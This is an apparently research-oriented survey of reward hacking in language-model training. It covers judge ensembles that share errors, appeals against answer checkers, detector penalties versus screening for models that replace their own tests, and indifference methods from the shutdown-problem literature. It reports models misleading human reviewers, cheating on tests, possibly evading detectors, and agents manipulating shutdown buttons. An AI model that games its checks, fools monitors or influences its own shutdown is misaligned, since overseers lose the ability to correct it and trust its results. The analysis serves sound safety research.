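Retraining judges until they agree is risky because they can agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with models that are small by current standards. Combining five separately pretrained reward models into an ensemble made reward hacking less frequent, but some hacks still got through. A policy trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which avoided errors in them. In each case, all five reward models gave these outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate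 in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a more exact account. Suppose $J$ judges score an answer, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. Averaging the judges leaves an error with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

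while their expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, is

$$\mathbb E[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The error variance of the averaged score and the disagreement between judges add up to $\sigma^2$. For two judges with $\sigma^2=1$ and independent errors, both quantities are 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.95 and the disagreement falls to 0.05. If the size of the individual errors is fixed, an override based on disagreement is least likely to trigger when the averaged score is least reliable. Adding judges hardly helps at a correlation of 0.9, because even an unlimited number would leave an error variance of 0.9.

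No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can distinguish an excellent answer from one that fools every judge. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, so if an error shared by all the judges were instead part of the true quality, every score would be the same. A designer therefore needs some outside measure of quality, such as an exact answer key.

The disagreement formula above also assumes that no judge is more generous than another. If one is, the formula gains a term for the constant difference between the judges' scores on a prompt. This difference raises disagreement without changing which answer scores best, and it may account for some of RaRE's gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Calibrating the judges against each other on each type of prompt would remove it and leave less disagreement for a policy to exploit.

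Afrin and Shihab's tests on real judges are small but give similar results. In one, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and judges picked the answer they rated best. A panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and it inflated the chosen answer's score much less. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of the gain may be different for stronger models.

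Under a disagreement mask, a policy gets no reward for a trick that fools only one judge, but full reward for one that fools both. We expect training to favour tricks that fool both judges, if the policy can find them. A falling override rate could mean that the judges have improved, that the policy has improved, or that the policy has found an error the judges share.

### Discounting a score and subtracting a penalty

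Instead of switching the objective off at a threshold, a designer can let the reward depend smoothly on disagreement. The reward-discounting method from Singha, UARD, does so by division. If $\mu$ is the average estimated value of an action and $U$ the combined disagreement among value estimates and annotators, its score is

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda U}$$

The proofs that uncertainty lowers this score assume that $\mu$ is positive. When $\mu$ is negative, uncertainty raises the score toward zero. In the gridworlds, the assumption held for the squares that mattered, since the deceptive squares were worth 4 or 8 points and the true goal was worth 10.

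The "caution" method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts a weighted measure of uncertainty, $\alpha$, from the estimated reward, giving $\hat r-\lambda\alpha$. To compute $\alpha$, it trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. An answer with a large prediction error is treated as unfamiliar. Exploration methods often add a bonus for this kind of error instead of a penalty.

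The table shows the results of both rules for pairs of ratings on a scale centred at zero. The uncertainty is half the gap between the two ratings, and $\lambda=1$.

| Ratings from two judges | Average | Divided by 1 + half the gap | Half the gap subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 and +2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 and 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |

Dividing an answer's score by the judges' disagreement rewards disagreement on bad answers. If two answers both average −1, the disputed one finishes half a point ahead, so a policy that is likely to fail can score higher by splitting the judges. A full mask, which gives the answer the group's average, often raises its score even more. Subtracting the disagreement instead leaves the disputed answer a point behind. Dai and colleagues faced a similar problem with a bonus that could have made a wrong answer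 look worthwhile, so they capped it to keep it from turning a negative score positive.

Whether a score is negative often depends only on where the designers put zero. Dividing a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 by 2 lowers it to 0.1. If the training program first subtracts 0.5 to centre the scale, the score becomes −0.3, and dividing by 2 gives −0.15, which is 0.35 on the original scale, so the same discount now raises the score. Keeping all scores non-negative until after the division avoids this. Subtracting a discount lowers the score by the same amount wherever zero is, which suits Yu and colleagues, who centre their rewards.

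Singha argues against subtracting a penalty for disagreement because a large penalty can push a good score below zero and make learning unstable. But an override channel needs a penalty large enough to remove the gain from fooling one judge. If both judges rate an answer −2 and the policy then gets one of them to rate it +2, the average rises to 0, and a small penalty would leave most of that gain. With two judges, subtracting half the gap between their ratings from the average always leaves the lower rating, here −2, so the policy gains nothing. Subtracting a smaller fraction of the gap would still let the policy raise its score by fooling one judge.

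Yu and colleagues tested a penalty in a system that picks the best of many answers. Without the penalty, a reward model choosing from 512 answers to grade-school mathematics problems was right 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from. With the penalty, it was right 81.1% of the time. They used the penalty only to select among finished answers, so no policy could adapt to it.

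A penalty on disagreement during training would also lower the reward for unusual answers that are correct. Disagreement was barely related to quality on ordinary answers, so Bukharin and colleagues expect that penalising it everywhere would add noise. Penalising only large disagreements would avoid much of that noise, but the designers would again have to choose a threshold.

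## Confused reviewers, appeals and detectors as override evidence

Designers can rely on the verdict of a reviewer, such as a person, a language model or a detector, instead of comparing two automatic scores. Training changes the material that any of these reviewers receives, so it can also change the verdict.

### What training did to human reviewers

The best-known experiment with people is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward that is a proxy for human judgement. The researchers applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models and asked people to check the models' outputs from before and after training.

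In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers stated their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

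On QuALITY, reviewers approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 65.1% after. On APPS, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models became barely more accurate. Reviewers checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

These results show that training made wrong outputs harder to judge, but not that a model sought confusion to escape an objective. The experiment had no override, so the policy gained nothing when a reviewer couldn't decide, and the reward favoured outputs that looked right. Training also made reviewers mistaken more than confused. On the reading task, more of them marked wrong answers as correct with full confidence, and a reviewer that confident would approve the answer without triggering the override. It is hard to say whether doubt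 also increased, because Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage the 50% answer.

One finding more closely resembles the invented example of tangled code. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests instead, which the incorrect programs often passed. If unreadable code had triggered a lenient review, the policy would already have been producing some of the required evidence.

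The size of the effect is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A policy trained under these conditions can still learn to sound correct even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna et al. supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

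They tested only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. In their control run, which used the newer model but restored the truncated passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but not, by itself, why the original policy hacked its reward. For the programming task, they note that a limit of 384 tokens per answer may have encouraged dense code, which would be a more ordinary reason for the loss of readability.

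*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many training systems truncate their inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. This defence has some force for override channels, where designers may have only a hurried reviewer available. But the 24- and 18-point rises are best read as showing what can happen when a poorly informed judge provides the reward, not as an estimate for RLHF in general.

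*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths became more common on a set of marketplace tasks. Again, the training rewarded approval, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a policy would do if it gained from a reviewer's doubt.

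### Appeals against a rule-based checker

The closest working version of an intent override is an appeal. A rule-based checker compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer, and a language model rereads some of the rejected answers and can overturn the rejection. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the reference answer is 448/15625 and the policy writes the equal decimal 0.028672, but a checker that expects a fraction rejects it.

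The specified objective here is the checker's verdict, the override evidence is the language model's judgment that the answer is right, and the fallback is the full reward of 1. The training program starts appeals by sending each rejected answer to the language model with probability $q$, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1. The policy can therefore influence whether an appeal succeeds but not whether one takes place.

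This sampling limits the incentive to write for the appeal judge. Suppose a contrived wrong answer would win a fraction $w$ of its appeals. The checker gives it no reward, so its average reward is $qw$. It does better than an honest attempt only if $qw>H$, where $H$ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Even an answer that wins every appeal does better only on problems that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. If every rejected answer went to appeal, the same answer would do better on any problem the policy didn't always solve.

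On the hardest problems, however, a single false success has a large effect. If the checker rejects all eight answers in a group and no appeal succeeds, GRPO makes no update. At $q=0.1$ there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight goes to appeal. If exactly one appeal succeeds, that answer's advantage is +2.65 after division by the standard deviation and the other seven get −0.38, so the whole update for that problem depends on one decision by the appeal judge.

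#### Correcting the average instead of the answer

Cai and colleagues also use appeals to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers, known as its false-negative rate. Because only a fraction $q$ of the rejected answers go to appeal, they divide the number of overturned verdicts by $q$ to estimate how many correct answers the checker missed. Leaving out two tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the estimate is

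$$\widehat{FN}=\frac{n_{\text{overturned}}}{q},\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{\widehat{FN}}{\widehat{FN}+n_{\text{accepted}}}$$

Each batch contains 1,024 answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of them, about 62 of the 624 rejected ones go to appeal, and 10 of those succeed. The program then estimates that the checker wrongly rejected 100 of 500 correct answers, or 20%. It smooths this figure over time, with a weight of 0.9 on the old value and 0.1 on the new one.

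The correction replaces the usual advantage with $\hat\rho$ for an accepted answer and $\hat\rho-1$ for a rejected one. At a rate of 20%, these are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer gets +0.2 four times out of five and −0.8 the other time, which averages to zero. A wrong answer that the checker always rejects gets −0.8. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

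Suppose a wrong answer wins its appeal. If the program grants the appeal, the answer earns 1 and probably becomes more likely. If the program only corrects the average, the answer still gets about −0.8. The false success raises the estimate for that batch from 100/500 to 110/510, which moves the smoothed rate from 20% to about 20.2%. Every answer's coefficient rises by the same 0.002, so the answer that fooled the judge gains no advantage over the others.

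The drawback is that a correct answer keeps its penalty when the checker wrongly rejects it. If the checker rejects every decimal, a correct decimal receives −0.8 every time, however many appeals would have succeeded. The policy can adapt harmlessly by writing fractions, but adapting could do more harm if the checker rejected a whole class of valid solutions. The proof for the correction assumes that the checker is equally likely to wrongly reject any correct answer. In a simulation where it wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, average accuracy was still higher with the correction (31.9%) than without it (17.6%).

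The reason the method helps is less clear than the formula suggests. Changing $\hat\rho$ shifts all the coefficients equally, and Cai and colleagues note that such a shift has no effect on average in an idealised update. It matters only because of features of real training, such as small batches and limits on step size. Accuracy also changed little when they deliberately supplied the wrong rate. The benefit may therefore come more from how the method scales its updates than from the information in the appeals.

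The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Checker only | Language-model judge only | Appeals granted | Appeals with average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

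Granting appeals did worse than using the flawed checker alone in three of the four models, and adding the average correction did best in all four. These results may not separate the two uses of an appeal, because the paper describes the corrected runs inconsistently. In one place it says the appeal verdicts were used only to estimate the rate, and in another that they also restored rewards. If those runs also granted appeals, the table shows that the correction improves on granting alone, but not how well the correction would do by itself.

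#### How wrong answers win appeals

Accepting wrong answers on appeal is a plausible reason that granting appeals gave poor results. On 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one in which Qwen had miscopied the problem and then repeatedly written empty answer boxes.

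An appeal judge also sees a higher share of wrong answers than the checker did, because the checker has already accepted most of the correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 appealed answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge would then accept 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the successful appeals would be errors.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much worse such a judge's error rate can become when a policy trains against it. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without a reference, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of models from three families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, also passed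 more of the wrong answers, 44% before training and 55% after.

The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason, it was right 76–88% of the time, and the gap shrank to 9–13 points. High accuracy limits the gap less when the judge hears appeals, because the judge then reads only rejected answers, most of which may be wrong even when the policy is good.

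Zhou found that requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. An appeal judged this way is much harder to win by presentation alone, but the judge must be able to solve the problem itself.

Cai and colleagues do not report whether their policies learned to win appeals. They give only each method's average appeal success rate on one model, which was 23% when the program granted appeals and 27% with the correction. If the success rate had climbed during training while the share of appealed answers that were actually correct had not, that would have suggested the policies were manufacturing override evidence.

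### What a policy takes from its judge to new questions

A trick that wins one appeal matters less if it works on only one problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors carry over, in 814 training runs with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and abstaining was a fallback that always earned 0.5.

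Errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions, because the policy had memorised those answers one at a time. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions.

A judge's errors about a whole kind of question strongly affected the model's answers to other questions of that kind. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named 187 capitals of former states in a test set. Among its 750 training questions, it correctly answered only 12 about such capitals, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals. To confirm that the rejections were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand. The trained model refused to name 5% of the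 former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

The payoff condition explains the direction of this change. When the judge rejects nearly every correct answer of some kind, an honest attempt is worth close to 0 and the fallback is worth 0.5. The judge could reject even answers it rated as probably correct. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% probability of being correct, but its acceptance threshold at that setting was above 98%. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model still correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

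A jury of five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Training on their majority vote removed 85% of the former-state capitals in one of the two models tested and 95% in the other. The loss was not visible in the total number of refusals, because the models refused about as many known answers overall when trained with judges (25.5 per 100 questions) as with equally strict random graders (26.6).

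For an override channel, the comparison suggests that a general way of writing could spread to other problems, while an argument tailored to one problem would not. In support of this, Yue and Vance found that when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Length is a matter of form, as are habits such as dense code or heavily qualified prose. However, their main results come from short factual answers, and in one attempt at a different refusal task the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

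### When nobody can read the verdict

Some outputs leave the training program without a usable score, either because the policy ignored the required format or because the judge returned text from which the program can't extract a number. If the program masks these outputs, it creates an override channel that a policy could trigger by writing badly enough.

Researchers commonly give such outputs the lowest score. Yue and Vance gave the policy's malformed replies 0, the same as a rejected answer and less than an honest "I don't know". Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge to score answers to scientific questions against a list of weighted criteria. When the program couldn't parse the judge's reply, the policy's answer also received 0.

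Scoring an unreadable verdict as 0 sometimes punishes a good answer for the judge's mistake, which adds noise. But a policy can't gain by confusing the judge, because 0 is the lowest possible score. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, a policy could gain by making the verdict on a wrong answer unreadable.

### Penalising or screening out what a detector flags

When a detector flags an output, for example for cheating on software tests, the training program can subtract a penalty from the reward or screen the output out of the update. Screening is the same as masking, as with Cursor's discarded tool calls.

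A benchmark from December 2025 compares the two responses directly. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO, in an environment where the model could replace the function that tested its code, though they did not tell it so. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. With no intervention, it discovered the flaw in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated about 79% of the time. Another 14% of the time, they solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests.

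With a perfect detector, penalties brought cheating to about 0%, while screening left 0.9%. Attempts to replace the tests also grew under screening. The detector flagged an answer only when the replaced tests concealed a wrong solution, so a correct solution that also replaced the tests kept its full reward. Penalizing cheating answers probably weakened the habit of replacing tests in general. Screening removed the cheating answers without penalizing them, and correct answers that replaced the tests continued to reinforce the habit.

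The researchers degraded the detector by flipping some of its verdicts at random, and tried two realistic detectors, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and a language-model judge. Penalties still suppressed cheating better than screening did. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. But inaccurate penalties reduced coding ability more, since they punished honest work. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.3.

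#### What a false flag is worth

The two responses give the policy opposite incentives when the detector flags an honest answer by mistake. In the benchmark, a correct solution earned 3 points, proper formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If a group has 16 honest, properly formatted answers and 4 are correct, the average reward is 1.25. The table shows one answer's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, when the detector flags none of the answers and when it wrongly flags that one.

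| Answer | Not flagged | Flagged and screened out | Flagged and penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.75 | 0 | −3.56 |
| Correct | +2.25 | 0 | −0.56 |

Under screening, wrong answers in a style that attracts false flags can become more likely, as the masked outputs did in the three-outcome calculation. A policy that usually fails would drift toward honest work that looks like cheating. Under a penalty, a false flag lowers the reward for any answer, so training moves the policy away from whatever attracts flags, including good habits that resemble cheating.

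A penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the cases that the detector misses. Let $C$ be the reward for a correct solution, $d$ the share of cheating answers that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. With penalty $P$, cheating is worth less on average than an honest failure when

$$P>\frac{C}{d-f}$$

With $C=3$ and a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, the penalty has to exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75. The benchmark's penalty of 3 was too small, and in one run with such a detector the model learned to cheat. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented this. At 70% accuracy the penalty has to exceed 7.5, which would add a lot of noise to honest training. Many runs with weak detectors still avoided cheating at a penalty of 3, perhaps because the model seldom found the flaw by chance within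 200 steps.

The benchmark does not establish whether any policy learned to attract false flags. A policy could not have learned this from randomly flipped verdicts, because every style of answer is equally likely to be flagged by mistake. It could have learned it with the two realistic detectors. In one screening run with each detector, the share of answers screened out rose above half of the batch, and most of the few that remained were cheating answers the detector had missed.

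The researchers suspected that the policy was learning to evade the detector, and published work shows that policies can do so under enough training pressure. In the runs where cheating took hold, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. But both missed cheating and false flags lower accuracy, so a policy drifting toward answers that the detector wrongly flags would also reduce it, while raising the share of answers screened. The environment contained the true tests, so counting the honest failures among the screened answers early and late in each run would separate the two explanations.

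## Removing the payoff from triggering an override

Training does not favour manufactured evidence if an override is worth no more than complying. The simplest way to ensure this is to penalise every trigger. In the payoff condition, a penalty of $c$ lowers the value of the fallback from $F$ to $F-c$, so the policy gains nothing by contriving an override once $F-c\le H$, where $H$ is the value of complying. Complying is worth least on hard prompts, so those prompts determine how large the penalty must be. If the fallback is worth 0.9 and complying is worth 0.1 on the hardest prompts, the penalty must be at least 0.8.

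Cursor's negative examples were a penalty of this kind. But some outputs that trigger an override are correct, unlike a broken tool call. Suppose a coding task includes a faulty test that demands the wrong result. The policy can write a correct program and point out the contradiction in a comment, which sends the program to a reviewer who gives it 0.9. Or it can copy the mistake, which earns 0.5 on average. Training favours the correct program if there is no penalty. The penalty reduces that program's reward to 0.1, so training favours copying the mistake instead, and the designers never learn about the faulty test. The cheating benchmark's penalties for false flags had a similar drawback.

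Soares and colleagues object to penalties on more general grounds. An agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers will look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection is weaker against a penalty on every trigger, because the training program can always detect when an override took effect. It is stronger if the designers try to penalize only contrived triggers, since the policy then gains by making a contrived trigger look genuine.

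### Neither seeking nor avoiding

Research on interruptible agents aims for agents that, in the words of Leike and colleagues, "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". In their test environment, an agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal. The direct path runs through a square that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it requires a longer walk. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the researchers want an agent that ignores it.

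They therefore judge the agent by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, and they warn that training on this score could introduce a bias. Masking is very similar, because it trains only on outputs that did not trigger the override.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that an agent's incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is not a very serious problem. It treats the desire for shutdown as a useful tripwire, because an agent that escaped control would switch itself off. This argument carries over poorly to override channels, because a policy keeps training and collecting the fallback reward after an override.

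*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to override channels, where designers want to see outputs that expose a real fault. They should therefore aim for training that neither rewards nor punishes an output merely for triggering an override.

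### The compensation payment

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. His alternative was to make the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

Later indifference methods do this with a payment at the moment when the agent's objective changes. The payment is the value the agent could expect under the old objective minus the value it can expect under the new one, both given that the switch has been triggered:

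$$C=\mathbb E[V_{\text{old}}\mid\text{switch}]-\mathbb E[V_{\text{new}}\mid\text{switch}]$$

Suppose an override takes effect while a coding agent is halfway through a long task. The agent's expected reward is 0.6 if it continues under the specified objective and 0.9 under the inferred intent. The payment is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which lowers the override's value to 0.6, the same as complying. If the override were worth less than complying, the payment would be positive.

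The compensating reward has to be calculated from estimates, and any error in it leaves an incentive of the same size. In the table, the true values are always 0.6 and 0.9.

| Estimate for complying | Estimate after the override | Payment | True worth of triggering | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 toward triggering |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 toward avoiding |
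| 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | None, because the errors cancel |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small error. If seven runs in a group score 0.60 and the eighth triggers the override, the eighth gets the same advantage whether it scores 0.61 or 0.90. Ordinary variation among the other seven scores would weaken this effect, but groups with nearly equal scores are common on very easy and very hard prompts.

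Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add that the calculation must use the agent's own estimates wherever these differ from the truth. A policy trained by gradients need not contain any such estimates. Its training depends on the average reward it actually receives in each branch, which changes as the policy improves. If complying is worth 0.36 when the designers set the compensatory reward, a value of −0.54 makes triggering the override worth 0.36 too. Once complying is worth 0.6, triggering is still worth 0.36, so the policy loses 0.24 by triggering.

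Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate their method with a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later it sells drinks at the bar. Humans spot-check 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point for each wrong wristband decision they find. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half the guests are old enough, and judging by looks is correct two-thirds of the time. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns the robot about 0.50 points per guest. The robot instead gives one to everybody, because that earns 0.99.

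This robot manufactures evidence much as a policy might, using an early action to set the condition for a later reward. With a compensatory reward between the two jobs, extra drink sales no longer make a wristband more valuable. The robot goes back to judging guests by their looks and still serves anyone with a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in general that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one after it.

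### Compensation based on the untriggered cases

In the version by Soares and colleagues, the first term is instead the value the agent expects under the old objective given that nobody presses the button. They prove that an agent rewarded this way will not give up any value just to change the probability of a press. But they also show that it may arrange for presses to happen after bad luck.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the override button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, and the agent also receives that amount when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

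Masking an output and leaving it out of the group's average, as RaRE does, gives the same reward, because the output in effect receives the average reward of the others. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. If the override never triggers, the average reward is 0.5. If every wrong answer triggers it, only right answers remain, so the masked ones in effect also receive 1. The update derived earlier for Skywork's third rule, $p\,\nabla q$, increases accuracy on finished answers, which is the value of the objective given no trigger. This kind of mask is therefore an indifference method, and Skywork's growing share of truncated answers is what one would expect from the coin example.

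Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this flaw by calculating both terms from what has already happened when the switch occurs. After tails, the old objective is worth 0, so the agent receives 0 with or without the press, and the arm is useless. The equivalent in training would be to give a triggered answer the reward it would have earned, rather than what the other answers earned.

### Paying in the units of a faulty objective

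That repair has a serious drawback when the output is already complete. If the specified objective would give an output $r(y)$ and the fallback gives it $f(y)$, full compensation makes its reward

$$f(y)+\bigl(r(y)-f(y)\bigr)=r(y)$$

With this compensation, the override has no effect on training. A correct decimal that the checker wrongly rejects would earn 1 on appeal and then lose 1 in compensation. A program that cheats on its tests would get 0 from the fallback and then 1 in compensation for the reward that the detector removed. The method protects the specified objective from manufactured evidence equally well whether that objective is right or wrong.

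Designers can keep part of the override's effect by adding the same adjustment to the reward of every triggered output. This adjustment is the outputs' average score under the specified objective minus their average fallback score. Outputs that the fallback scores higher still get more reward than those it scores lower. Suppose two triggered answers would each score 0.3 under the specified objective, and a reviewer gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The adjustment is −0.3, so their final rewards are 0.5 and 0.1. The policy still learns which answer the reviewer preferred, but triggering the override brings no gain on average. However, if the specified objective undervalues a whole class of answers, this adjustment keeps the class's average reward at that low value.

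Compensation works better in long tasks, where the policy still has choices to make after the switch. The compensation doesn't depend on those choices, so the policy can learn the rest of the task under the inferred intent. The work it did before the switch would still earn its value under the old objective. This suits an agent that a supervisor redirects halfway through a job, but most of the override channels discussed so far act on finished answers.

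### Carey's and Thornley's objections

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that a simple form of indifference is brittle. In his games, an AI has a 10% chance of having a faulty reward function, and acting on the fault loses the human 50 points in half of those cases. When shut down, the AI receives the reward it would have expected from that point on. If bypassing the shutdown button slightly lowers the AI's reward, it accepts shutdown and the human can expect 0.9 points. If bypassing the button slightly raises its reward, for example because the AI can reuse the button's hardware, the AI always bypasses it when its reward function is faulty. No strategy then gives the human a positive expected score.

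A larger compensating reward could make the AI exactly indifferent between the two routes, but Carey points out that its choice would then often be undefined. This matters less for gradient training. When two kinds of output receive the same average reward, the reward doesn't push the policy toward either, so the policy stays roughly where it was, apart from side effects such as the probability shifts in the three-outcome calculation. Indifference is still brittle under gradient training, because if the compensation is exact but tangled code is also slightly more likely to pass the tests, training will favour tangled code and overrides will become more common.

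Soares and colleagues found a related weakness in their compensation scheme. The agent won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working as it builds new subsystems. A compensated policy would likewise gain nothing by keeping its outputs easy to review, so the override evidence could become less informative even if the policy never tried to trigger an override.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, most of which look innocuous. The first is that such an agent will try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

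The second theorem shows that such a preference is hard to avoid. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefer more facts in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and its rankings are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. An override with a single fixed fallback has the same problem, because the fallback can match at most one level of ordinary performance.

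According to the third theorem, patient agents will sacrifice something they value to influence whether the button is pressed. An agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown before the second step. Training a policy on long tasks requires this patience, so a small penalty for contriving evidence early in a task may not deter it.

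Thornley notes that Armstrong's payment escapes the theorems because it violates one of their conditions, which is that an agent's preference between two outcomes must not depend on the other options available. He thinks the approach shows some promise but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found. He also doubts that developers could simply train an agent to be averse to manipulating the button. The aversion might cover only the methods that came up in training, or be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

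In reply to the first theorem, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and that an agent that cares about human wishes will also mind disobeying. The theorem's conditions describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. The reply is reasonable for an agent that understands the request and cares about it, but it doesn't help with drift, because a gradient update depends on the reward for an output and not on what a reviewer's intervention means.

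Thorstad also criticizes a training method that grew out of Thornley's work. Cullen and colleagues reward agents for doing well in runs of any given length while having no preference between lengths. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Likewise, a policy that is neutral about overrides gets no push toward complying when complying is better, as happened under Skywork's third rule.

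### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

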